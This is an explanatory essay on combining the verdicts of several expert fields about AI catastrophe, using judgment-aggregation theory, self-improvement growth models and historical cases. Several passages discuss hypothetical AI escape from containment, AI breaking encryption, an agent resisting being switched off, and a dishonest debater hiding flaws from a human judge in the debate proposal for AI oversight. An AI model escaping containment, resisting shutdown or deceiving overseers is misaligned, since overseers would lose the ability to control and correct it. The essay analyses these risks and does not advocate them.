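Someone who practises piecewise deference might get a clear verdict from every field and still be unable to accept them all. The verdicts may contradict one another, or together imply something that every expert rejects. Both can happen even if each expert's views are consistent.

In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, Christian List (2005) imagines three experts reporting on air pollution in a city. They must decide whether the average level of small particles is above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, whether a level above that would significantly raise residents' risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents do face a significantly higher risk.

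| | Pollution is above the level | If it is, residents face a higher risk | Residents face a higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant broke it, while only a minority find both.

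With more premises, a majority can accept each premise while every member rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree, by two votes to one each time, that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they could bear the loss. But each employee rejects a different premise, so all three vote against buying the device. The same could happen with five people who each doubt a different claim in the five-part argument. Every claim would win by four votes to one, but nobody would accept the whole argument.

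List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered voting rules that accept any combination of consistent individual views, give everyone equal weight, and decide every claim in the same way from the votes on that claim alone. When the claims are connected, as premises and conclusions are, no such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers.

Majority voting avoids this problem when an odd number of people can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. The majority's views are then those of the person in the middle, which are consistent. AI researchers may come fairly close to this, since Field found that their opinions fell into two clusters. But nobody knows whether opinions across all five fields line up this way.

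### Letting specialists vote on their own premise

Piecewise deference avoids the dilemma by giving up equal weight and equal treatment of claims. List describes a formal version, the distributed premise-based procedure. The group divides into teams, one for each premise, and each team takes a majority vote only on its own premise. The group then derives the conclusion from the results without voting on it, so no vote can contradict the conclusion.

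List makes the best formal case for piecewise deference, because he can calculate when it beats having everyone vote on every premise. He relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, by which a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, provided that each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Smaller teams of specialists lose some of that benefit, so their members have to be more reliable to make up for it.

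Suppose 50 people have to judge two premises, and each person is right about either premise 60 per cent of the time. If all 50 vote on both, the majority is right about each premise about 92 per cent of the time. If they split into two teams of 25, one for each premise, and specialising doesn't improve their judgement, that figure falls to about 85 per cent. But once specialising raises each person's accuracy to just over 64 per cent, each team does better than the full group.

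That is a modest improvement, and most specialists probably gain far more from their training. The required gain is larger when there are more premises or when people are already good at judging them. List calculates that with 52 people and four premises, specialists' accuracy must rise from 60 to 69 per cent, or from 75 to 91 per cent.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

These figures hold only if the errors are independent, and forecasts about AI have often been wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews predictions that 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) made in 2022. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters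 9.7 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Todd found a similar pattern in more recent forecasts.

Forecasters are not always wrong as a group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7 per cent, though forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. But even an occasional shared error limits how reliable a majority can be. If there is a one in five chance that a whole field has the wrong answer because of the same false assumption, its majority will be wrong at least a fifth of the time, however large the field is.

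The 2022 tournament also gives some evidence on whether specialising makes forecasts more accurate. Over the 38 questions with known answers, experts forecasting in their own domain were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. So a layperson has good reason to defer to specialists, but skilled generalists may do just as well on questions like these. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI progress, although neither group did well.

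List's procedure also requires agreement on which claims are the premises and who the specialists are. In his pollution example, the majority votes that pollution is above a threshold and that pollution above it would raise residents' health risk, which implies that residents face a higher risk. But if the committee treats the pollution level and the residents' risk as its premises, it has to conclude that pollution above the threshold would not raise the risk. The result also depends on the specialists. If Expert 1 decides the pollution level and Expert 2 decides its effect, the committee rejects the claim that residents face a higher risk, but it accepts that claim if Expert 3 replaces Expert 2.

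There is no agreed list of premises for AI risk. Carlsmith uses six, and Cappelen and colleagues use two. People also disagree about who the specialists on containment are. The choice could change the verdict, since the safety researchers and academics in Field's study disagreed sharply about the off switch.

Finally, the premises have to settle the conclusion. List points out that they don't always do so even in his own example, since residents might face a higher risk for some reason other than particles. Similarly, an AI catastrophe could happen even if the five-part argument fails. The procedure also counts only yes and no votes, not how confident each field is. If every field is 60 per cent sure of its claim, all five vote yes and the group treats the whole argument as established. But if the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is only 0.6⁵, or about 8 per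 cent.

That last problem is serious for anyone who wants a probability of catastrophe, but it does not undermine List's main result, that dividing a question among specialists can produce better answers than having everyone judge everything. For AI, nobody can say how much better the answers would be, because nobody knows how reliable the specialists are or how many errors they share.

### Voting on the conclusion

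The obvious alternative is to ask everyone about the whole question and take the majority answer, a simple form of whole-question deference. This method is strongly biased towards "no" when the conclusion needs several claims to be true.

Suppose all five claims in the argument are true, and each person is right about each claim 80 per cent of the time. A person accepts the whole argument only if they accept all five claims, which happens with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Most people will therefore reject it, and the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be wrong. For the majority to be right, each person has to be right about each claim more than 87 per cent of the time, since 0.87 is roughly the fifth root of one half. With two claims, the threshold is 71 per cent.

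The same people would seldom raise a false alarm. If four of the five claims are true and one is false, a person accepts all five only by being right about the four and wrong about the fifth, which has a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8 per cent. A vote on the conclusion therefore suits a group that mainly wants to avoid false alarms, but is much less suitable if missing a real danger would be worse.

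Counting how many experts expect a catastrophe would be subject to this bias, but Grace and colleagues asked for a probability, which avoids it as long as people report their real uncertainty.

### When everyone rejects what the experts imply

Letting specialists decide the premises removes the bias, but it can lead the group to a conclusion that nobody in it believes. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, illustrate this with a committee on climate change. Half the members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, and the other half on whether emissions above it would cause global warming. The committee lets each half decide its own claim and promises to respect any judgement that all the members share.

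| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | True | False | False |
| Experts on the effect of emissions | False | True | False |

If the committee follows its experts on both premises, it has to conclude that there will be warming. But every member, including every expert, thinks there will not be. The committee must either overrule its experts on at least one premise or accept a conclusion that every member rejects.

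Dietrich and List proved that this is a general problem. A group may want to allow any consistent set of individual views, let at least two members or subgroups each have the final say on a claim, and accept whatever everyone accepts. If the claims are connected, no rule can do all of this without sometimes producing a contradiction. Claims are connected if any two of them, or their denials, can conflict once the group has settled enough of the others. For example, the two premises about emissions are consistent by themselves but conflict once everyone has agreed that there will be no warming.

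Herzberg (2014) proved in *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?* that the problem remains even when experts give probabilities, which leave room for doubt. An invented example about AI shows how large the clash can be. Suppose, for simplicity, that catastrophe can happen only if AI systems become capable of taking power and people then fail to contain them.

| | AI becomes capable of taking power | If it does, containment fails | Catastrophe |
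|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Security researchers | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Each field's verdict on its own claim | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Both fields put the probability of catastrophe at 9 per cent, but somebody who accepts each field's verdict on its own claim gets 81 per cent. The two methods of deference give different answers even though these verdicts supply every number the calculation needs, unlike the cases where verdicts on the separate claims determine only a range of probabilities.

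Some sign of the first row appears in real surveys. Machine learning researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047, but their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was only 5 per cent. Many of them must therefore doubt some later step, and most of the later steps lie outside machine learning. We do not know whether security researchers have the opposite pattern of doubts.

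### Which should give way

Lewis's rule of finding the plausible expert class does not settle this case because one class may be best placed to answer the whole question and others to answer its parts. Dietrich and List say that the choice depends on which method is better at finding the truth, but they leave open which one that is. The answer depends on how competent people are inside and outside their own fields and on whether their judgements are independent.

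The case for following the parts is that the agreement in the example is misleading, because each group's reason is a claim that the other group knows more about and rejects. Machine learning researchers expect no catastrophe because they trust containment, and security researchers expect none because they doubt that AI will become capable enough.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Take one researcher from each field, who judge the two claims as the climate experts did, each accepting their own and rejecting the other. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time about their own field's claim and 60 per cent of the time about the other's. Suppose also that the two claims are independent and each began with an even chance, so the chance that both were true was 25 per cent. The odds on the capability claim are now

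(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.7

which is a probability of 73 per cent. The containment claim has the same probability, so the chance that both are true is about 53 per cent. Both researchers said there would be no catastrophe, yet anyone who knows their reasons should now think it about twice as likely as before.

The result is less dramatic if people are better at judging claims outside their field. If they are right about those claims 70 per cent of the time, the chance that both claims are true is 40 per cent. The chance would stay at 25 per cent only if outsiders were as reliable as specialists.

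Enough outsiders can still outvote a specialist. List cites a result that the best voting rule gives each person a weight proportional to log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is how often that person is right. A specialist who is right 80 per cent of the time then counts for about 3.4 outsiders who are right 60 per cent of the time, so four such outsiders should prevail. Strict piecewise deference ignores outsiders and so discards some evidence. But the outsiders' errors would have to be independent, and four people who have read the same newspaper article should count more like one person than four.

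The case for following the experts' verdict on the conclusion is that they may have evidence about it that isn't evidence about any particular premise. An accountant who knows how much money is in the bank can tell that some entry in the books is wrong without knowing which one. Someone might similarly reject a prediction of AI catastrophe because many earlier predictions of technological disaster failed, and infer that one of the premises must be false. List and Pettit note that a group can also restore consistency by giving up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. If all the experts had good evidence of this kind, their agreement about the conclusion should count for a great deal, even against their own verdicts on the premises.

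It is hard to tell from people's track records who has such evidence about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately people answered short-run questions and how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were.

It makes sense to find out why the experts reject the conclusion. If they doubt a claim from another field, the judgement of specialists on that claim should count most. If they have separate evidence about the conclusion, that evidence also deserves weight, and one of the claims supporting the conclusion may need to be re-examined. A figure such as the 5 per cent median does not show which reason the experts had.

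### Conditions that remove the clash

Dietrich and List identify circumstances in which a group can respect both its experts and its unanimous judgements. In one, at least one member always defers to the others on the claims those others are responsible for. In the climate example, this member would accept both premises and so could not consistently deny that there will be warming. The group would then no longer be unanimous in denying it. This solves the logical problem, but it should not much reassure anybody worried about overruling the group, because the specialists' verdicts could still imply a conclusion that 999 of 1,000 members reject.

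Another solution is for at least one member to take no view on matters that belong to other fields. A security researcher might expect containment of a highly capable system to fail but have no opinion on whether anyone will build one. That researcher cannot consistently rule out catastrophe, so again there is no unanimous rejection. This solution is better for AI because it removes opinions that had little basis. Surveys could encourage it by offering a "don't know" box for each claim, as the experts on flame retardants wanted. The drawback is that few people would be left to answer the whole question.

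The clash also cannot arise if the experts' claims are unconnected. Dietrich and List imagine people living on separate islands, where nothing true of one island bears on the others. Herzberg mentions similar ways to avoid the clash for probabilities: exclude sets of opinions that could bring experts' rights into conflict, or avoid questions that all depend on one another. The five claims about AI, however, are closely connected.

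### Three verdicts that cannot all be true

Verdicts can also conflict when nobody has an opinion on the overall conclusion. This is most likely when the fields' responsibilities overlap, so that several make claims about the same things.

*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells a story by the mathematician Ernst Specker. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes, each either empty or containing a gem. Every time the suitors open two of the boxes, exactly one of the two contains a gem. This is impossible if the boxes' contents are fixed, because at least two of the three must then be alike.

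Three fields could describe the future of AI in the same impossible way. Consider these claims:

- **Wide use:** firms and governments use AI for much of their important work.
- **Strict rules:** governments regulate AI strictly.
- **Hasty release:** developers release AI systems without thorough security tests.

Suppose economists find that organisations will use AI widely unless strict rules prevent it, so there will be either wide use or strict rules, but not both. Suppose also that historians of technology find that developers test thoroughly only when strict rules make them, so there will be either strict rules or hasty release, but not both, and that security researchers find that organisations will trust AI with important work if, and only if, developers have tested it thoroughly, so there will be either wide use or hasty release, but not both.

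| Verdicts accepted | What follows | Field contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Economists and historians | Wide use and hasty release go together | Security researchers |
| Historians and security researchers | Wide use and strict rules go together | Economists |
| Economists and security researchers | Strict rules and hasty release go together | Historians |

Each verdict is believable, and any two can be true together, but all three cannot. Anyone who accepts two must therefore reject the third. Piecewise deference requires accepting all three and provides no rule for choosing which to reject.

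Checking the fields against each other in pairs would not expose the problem. Suppose all three also give each of their claims an even chance of being true. Economists and historians then agree on the probability of the one claim they share, which is about strict rules, and every other pair of fields agrees on its shared claim too.

Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) show in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* that agreement of this kind guarantees that all the verdicts fit together only if their overlaps do not form a loop. The mathematician Vorob'ev proved this for probabilities in 1962. The economists' and historians' verdicts alone would have formed a chain, from wide use to strict rules to hasty release, and one could always have combined them. The security researchers' verdict joined the two ends of the chain and made a contradiction possible.

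The fields' verdicts can conflict even when no field is certain. In any possible future, either all three claims have the same truth value or exactly two of the three pairs differ. The probabilities that each pair differs can therefore add up to at most 2, an average of two-thirds. If each field is 90 per cent sure that its pair will differ, the total is 2.7, so at least one field is too confident.

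Kretz (2021), in *Consistent Rights on Property Spaces*, gives an exact test for whether a group can let different subgroups decide different claims without contradicting itself. For any set of claims that cannot all be true, but would be consistent if any one were removed, the subgroups deciding those claims must have at least one member in common. That person cannot consistently accept the whole set, so at least one subgroup will fail to agree on its claim, and the contradiction cannot arise. The three verdicts about AI form such a set. If no one is at once an economist, a historian of technology and a security researcher, all three fields can be unanimous and still contradict one another.

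## Questions that fall between the fields

Someone has to compare the three verdicts to notice that they contradict one another, and no field is responsible for doing that. The comparison involves answering connecting questions, which take at least five forms.

| Kind of connecting question | Example from AI |
|---|---|
| A probability that depends on another field's answer | How likely is containment to fail if the system inside can find flaws that no human has found? |
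| An input that one field borrows from another | Which forecast of AI's abilities should an economist put into a growth model? |
| Feedback between fields | If AI improves AI research, how much sooner does the next improvement come? |
| A word with several meanings | Does an "agent" that a company sells have goals in the decision theorist's sense? |
| The division of the question | If a company switches off a safeguard because it slows work down, has containment failed? |

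### Borrowed findings

An economist who models the effects of AI has to rely on somebody else's view of what it will be able to do, as Korinek and Suh did when they used a remark by Geoffrey Hinton. Researchers cannot avoid such borrowing, but they can easily leave out the conditions attached to a finding.

*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) gives an example. Climate scientists had reviewed the evidence on tipping points, changes such as the loss of an ice sheet that are hard to stop once they start. They concluded that several could reach their critical point this century, and warned that smooth projections might give people a false sense of security. The economist William Nordhaus cited their review to justify leaving tipping points out of estimates of economic damage. An economist checking his work would have found a reference to respectable climate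 science, and a climate scientist would have discovered the problem only by reading the economics.

### Words with several meanings

Decision theorists use "agent" to mean anything that chooses between options according to its preferences, while software companies usually use it to mean a language model that can use tools and carry out a task in many steps. Suppose a decision theorist proves that an agent with long-term goals has reason to resist being switched off, and a company announces that it has sold a million agents. The proof applies to the company's agents only if they have long-term goals, and nobody has shown that they do.

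"Capability" is similarly ambiguous. In machine learning it means something a model can do, while in computer security it can also mean a token that lets a program use a particular file or device. "The model has no dangerous capabilities" could mean either that the model isn't clever enough to do harm or that nobody has given it access to anything dangerous.

The economist Frank Knight proposed in 1921 using "risk" only where people know the probabilities, and called everything else "uncertainty". Security specialists often use "risk" for the likelihood of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do. An economist who follows Knight could deny that AI catastrophe is a "risk" without thinking it unlikely.

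### Cases that no part covers

Suppose a company removes a safeguard because it slows the engineers down, and an AI system then escapes. A security researcher might say that the safeguard didn't fail, because the company had removed it. An economist counting the firms that use AI would record the company as one more user. If both leave this case out of their estimates, the total risk estimate will omit it, though it may be one of the more likely ways for things to go wrong.

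Someone could revise the five claims to include it. But they would have to decide which events are worth including, and no discipline trains people to decide that for AI catastrophe as a whole.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

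The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are more serious. Each company found them separately, according to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards agency, but both companies, which had planned to switch to those standards in several years, now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

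The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Cryptographers had trusted the affected methods because, in the words of the joint statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". People had made almost all of those attempts, so the trust depended on attackers being about as good at mathematics as human cryptographers. Machine learning researchers were better placed than cryptographers to say when that would stop being true.

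A made-up example shows how much this could alter a verdict on containment. Suppose a security researcher thinks that containment has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the cryptography holds and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the researcher allows a 1 per cent chance that the system inside can break the cryptography, the overall chance of failure is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.6 ≈ 0.105

If machine learning researchers then report a 40 per cent chance that it can, the figure becomes

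0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30

The researcher has learned nothing new about barriers, but the probability of failure has nearly tripled.

AI can also help the defence. The companies tested the models before releasing them, so defenders have time to replace the weak methods. The probability of failure should then fall again, though how far is less certain, because HAWK also belongs to the generation of methods designed to resist new kinds of attack.

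Few people can check the December findings, because the companies are withholding their methods. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. Most security researchers have to trust this confirmation and revise their own judgments to match.

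### Would AI research speed itself up?

Companies already use AI to improve AI. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found algorithms that cut language model training time by 1 per cent. If each improvement in AI makes it better at AI research, progress could accelerate. This would affect every claim in the five-part argument, because institutions would have less time to adjust and developers would have less time to test each system.

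Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this loop for the case where the number of computer chips stays the same and only the software improves. Rearranged slightly, their equation is

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × (research effort)^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, or how much useful work a chip can do with them. The number *λ* measures the returns to research effort and is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The number *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the algorithms improve, and *θ* is a constant.

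Now suppose AI systems can do everything that human AI researchers do. When the algorithms become twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many of these systems, so research effort grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if the returns to research effort outweigh the rising difficulty of new ideas.

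Small differences in these numbers have large effects. Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes a year. Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as good.

| *λ* | *β* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 15% longer | 20 years |

Even in the top row, where progress accelerates without limit, it takes nearly six years to get that far. So "AI research will speed itself up" and "AI will improve overnight" are separate claims, though people arguing about an "intelligence explosion" often treat them as the same.

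Economists developed this kind of equation to study innovation in general, but they need data about AI research to estimate its parameters. Whitfill and Wu report that Ege Erdil and colleagues found that *λ* may exceed *β*, though the evidence was imperfect and varied across areas of research.

### Whether computing power limits progress

The simple version leaves out experiments. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million researchers sharing one chip would spend most of their time waiting for it. How much this slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which also determines how strongly weak links hold back growth.

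If the elasticity is above 1, clever planning can make up for missing experiments, and progress accelerates whenever *λ* is greater than *β*. If it is below 1, adding researchers soon has almost no effect. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on the two inputs, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double the research effort. Progress could then accelerate only if *β* were negative, meaning that new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

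They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing power per researcher, that suggests computing power can replace researchers. The estimate was 2.58, which means that if pay doubled relative to the price of computing, companies would use about six times as much computing power per researcher.

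But AI models also grew enormously during those years, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the useful input is the number of experiments on models close in size to the largest. The price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

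So the same 27 observations support opposite answers. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024 and assumed that every company had used the same ratio of research to training in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much.

Better accounts from the companies would help, but economists would still have to choose between the two versions. The choice depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones, which is a question for machine learning. It also depends on whether AI systems will become better at this than people. Whitfill and Wu point out that being able to extrapolate from small experiments leaves their conclusions unchanged only if that ability stays fixed.

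### Measuring experimental taste

Machine learning researchers have since measured something close to this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models' experimental taste, meaning how well they choose experiments and interpret the results. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second model, the same for every model tested, wrote the code. Being better at coding therefore gave a model no advantage.

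Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them try each task under the same conditions, and used the best human score as the standard. A model that reached that score with half the computing time received a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, ignoring how long they took, doubled about every 15 months throughout. So models are quickly learning to match an expert's results with less computing power, but are improving on those results much more slowly.

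The tasks were easier to judge than most research at a leading AI company, because the model could check its score within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They found no truly new component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the human experts' submissions either. The models might do better with a larger budget, since their attempts cost an average of $282, against $9,123 for an expert's.

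TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose problems, which they seem to be worse at. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model reported agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, while the paper estimates that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

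### From the measurement to a forecast

Experimental taste matters to Whitfill and Wu's question because, even if computing power limits research, AI systems that double what they learn from each experiment have in effect doubled the computing power. Suppose taste improves in proportion to *A*^*t*. Progress limited only by experiments would then accelerate if *λt* were greater than *β*. Putting TasteVal's figures straight into this condition would be a mistake, however, because the experiments in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate are close in size to the largest models, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn's all ran on one chip.

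Jaffe and Sherburn instead put their result into two existing models, and describe the outcomes as naive extrapolations. One model comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how shortages of human labour, computing power or data could weaken the loop. In that model, AI progress sustains itself only if each extra point on an index of AI capability raises research effort by about 15 per cent. The paper estimates the actual rise at only about 9 per cent, but leaves taste for later work.

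TasteVal supplies the missing estimate, which is that the multiplier has doubled for every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025. Each point therefore makes computing power for experiments go about 15 per cent further (ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.15). After adding this estimate, Jaffe and Sherburn found that progress in a fully automated company would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to researcher quality. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending.

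The other was the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will surpass people at everything. With Jaffe and Sherburn's figure, the probability that better taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. To get these results, they had to assume that models are improving as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments.

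| What the forecast needs | Where the concept comes from | Who can measure it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (*λ*) and difficulty of new ideas (*β*) | Economics of innovation | Machine learning researchers who track the efficiency of algorithms |
| How well labour replaces computing power | Economics of production | Economists with AI companies' accounts, once machine learning researchers say what counts as an experiment |
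| Taste | AI forecasting | Machine learning researchers who test models |
| Share of research that AI does | Economics of automation | AI companies |

Researchers can make mistakes when they use a quantity from another field. Jaffe and Sherburn, for instance, had to assume that "researcher quality" in Cunningham and colleagues' model did not already include taste. If it did, they counted the same improvement twice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI that does more research per chip from AI that can take over more kinds of research task, but sets aside the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the intelligence explosion.

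The evidence from 2026 makes acceleration look more likely than it did when Whitfill and Wu wrote, mainly because a shortage of experiments now seems easier to overcome. That evidence rests heavily on less than a year of rapid improvement. At the rate before December 2025, when the multiplier doubled every 15.7 points, each point would have made the same computing power go only about 4 per cent further. An economist who had never read TasteVal and a machine learning researcher who had never read Cunningham and colleagues could each answer their own part carefully and still have no good reason to believe or doubt the forecast.

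### Natural scientists and economists on climate damage

Climate researchers faced a similar problem decades earlier. Estimating the cost of global warming requires knowing how it will affect crops, coasts and ecosystems, and how the economy will respond. For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 experts from the natural and social sciences about the economic impact of warming. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reproduce the answers of the 18 who completed the questions on economic damage. The table shows each group's average central estimate of the share of world output that would be lost.

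| Group | Warming of 3°C by 2090 | Warming of 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The natural scientists expected almost nine times as much damage from 3°C of warming as the mainstream economists did. There were so few natural scientists that one or two pessimists could have raised their average a great deal. But the disagreement fits what each group studied, since natural scientists knew more about what warming could destroy and economists knew more about how people replace what they lose.

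The groups may also have meant different things by "damage." Experts who expected large losses tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, which cover goods and services that people buy and sell. The extinction of a species, for example, may hardly appear in those accounts.

Nordhaus's economic model used a loss of 1.33 per cent for 3°C of warming, which led to a recommended carbon tax of about $5 a ton in 1995. When Roughgarden and Schneider ran the same model many times with damages drawn from the range of expert answers, the median tax was about $23 and the average about $40. Anyone who had deferred only to economists because the question was about money would have missed most of that increase.

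Economists' views may have changed since. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) surveyed 738 economists, who widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century were likely to justify the costs. But they were answering a different question and had nearly three more decades of climate science to draw on. People deciding what to do in 1994 had to choose between the groups or find a way to combine their views.

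### The letter to the Queen

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed it coming. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a meeting of economists, officials, bankers and journalists to discuss her question. Besley and Hennessy (2009) set out the answer in a letter to her, *The Global Financial Crisis*.

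Besley and Hennessy wrote that everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly, and often doing it well by the usual standards. One large bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but risk managers mostly calculated the danger to particular loans and investments. Central bankers kept inflation low, as governments had told them to. This also kept interest rates low, and cheap credit helped to push up house prices. The result was a set of connected imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction". Besley and Hennessy thought people might have been right to see the individual risks as small, even though the risk to the whole system was vast.

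A single mortgage is unlikely to default in a given year, but a fall in house prices can make thousands default together. Deferring to each discipline on its own part of the AI risk question could go wrong in a similar way, because the parts may depend on the same unknown.

The letter only partly blames the division of labour. Some specialists were wrong about their own part, including the bankers who believed they had spread risks so widely that the risks had almost disappeared. Many people were also benefiting from the boom and did not want to hear that it would end. Some did see the danger, including the Bank for International Settlements, which repeatedly warned that markets were underpricing risk. Besley and Hennessy say that nobody foresaw the exact form, timing and severity of the crisis. A reader in 2006 looking only for a precise forecast would have found none and might have felt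 reassured.

### Arguments that nobody can check

In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that this kind of failure is built into modern knowledge. Nguyen discusses his argument in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*. Millgram observes that practical arguments now span many specialised fields. An argument for using a certain shielding in a nuclear reactor might start with premises from particle physics, draw inferences using chemistry and reach a conclusion in nuclear engineering. Each field has its own vocabulary and its own standards for a good argument, so no single person can check every step.

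Nguyen thinks the hardest part of Millgram's case concerns defeaters, the circumstances in which an argument that normally works does not. His example is a physical therapist who recommends an exercise to a patient with stiff shoulders. It helps, so the patient teaches it to friends. But the exercise only helps stiffness caused by hunching over a laptop, and it makes one rare nerve condition worse. The patient doesn't know to ask friends about these things, as the therapist would have.

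The same thing can happen to someone who borrows a conclusion from computer security. An engineer might reason that a stolen copy of an AI model would be useless because the company had encrypted it. Until 2026, few engineers would have thought to check whether an AI system could break the encryption. Millgram concludes that our confidence in an argument should not exceed our ability to catch its faults. By that standard, an argument that spans five fields would deserve very little confidence.

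If he is right, piecewise deference can fail even when every expert is reliable. A reader could identify the best security researchers and report their conclusion accurately, yet apply it to a case those researchers would have excluded.

### Obfuscated arguments

Splitting an argument into small steps that are each easy to check may not solve this. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a difficulty with that approach in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), which examines a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than people do. In the proposal, two systems argue for opposite answers, breaking their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, and a human judges the dispute. The hope is that an honest debater can always point to the false step in a dishonest argument.

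Barnes and Christiano had people play the debaters and found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step to reject.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose somebody argues that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claiming, for each range, that it does not contain the number's smallest factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. A checker who has no idea where the factor is should give each claim a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, and may need an impossibly long search to find the false one. The checker can still be certain that the argument is wrong, even though every step looks sound.

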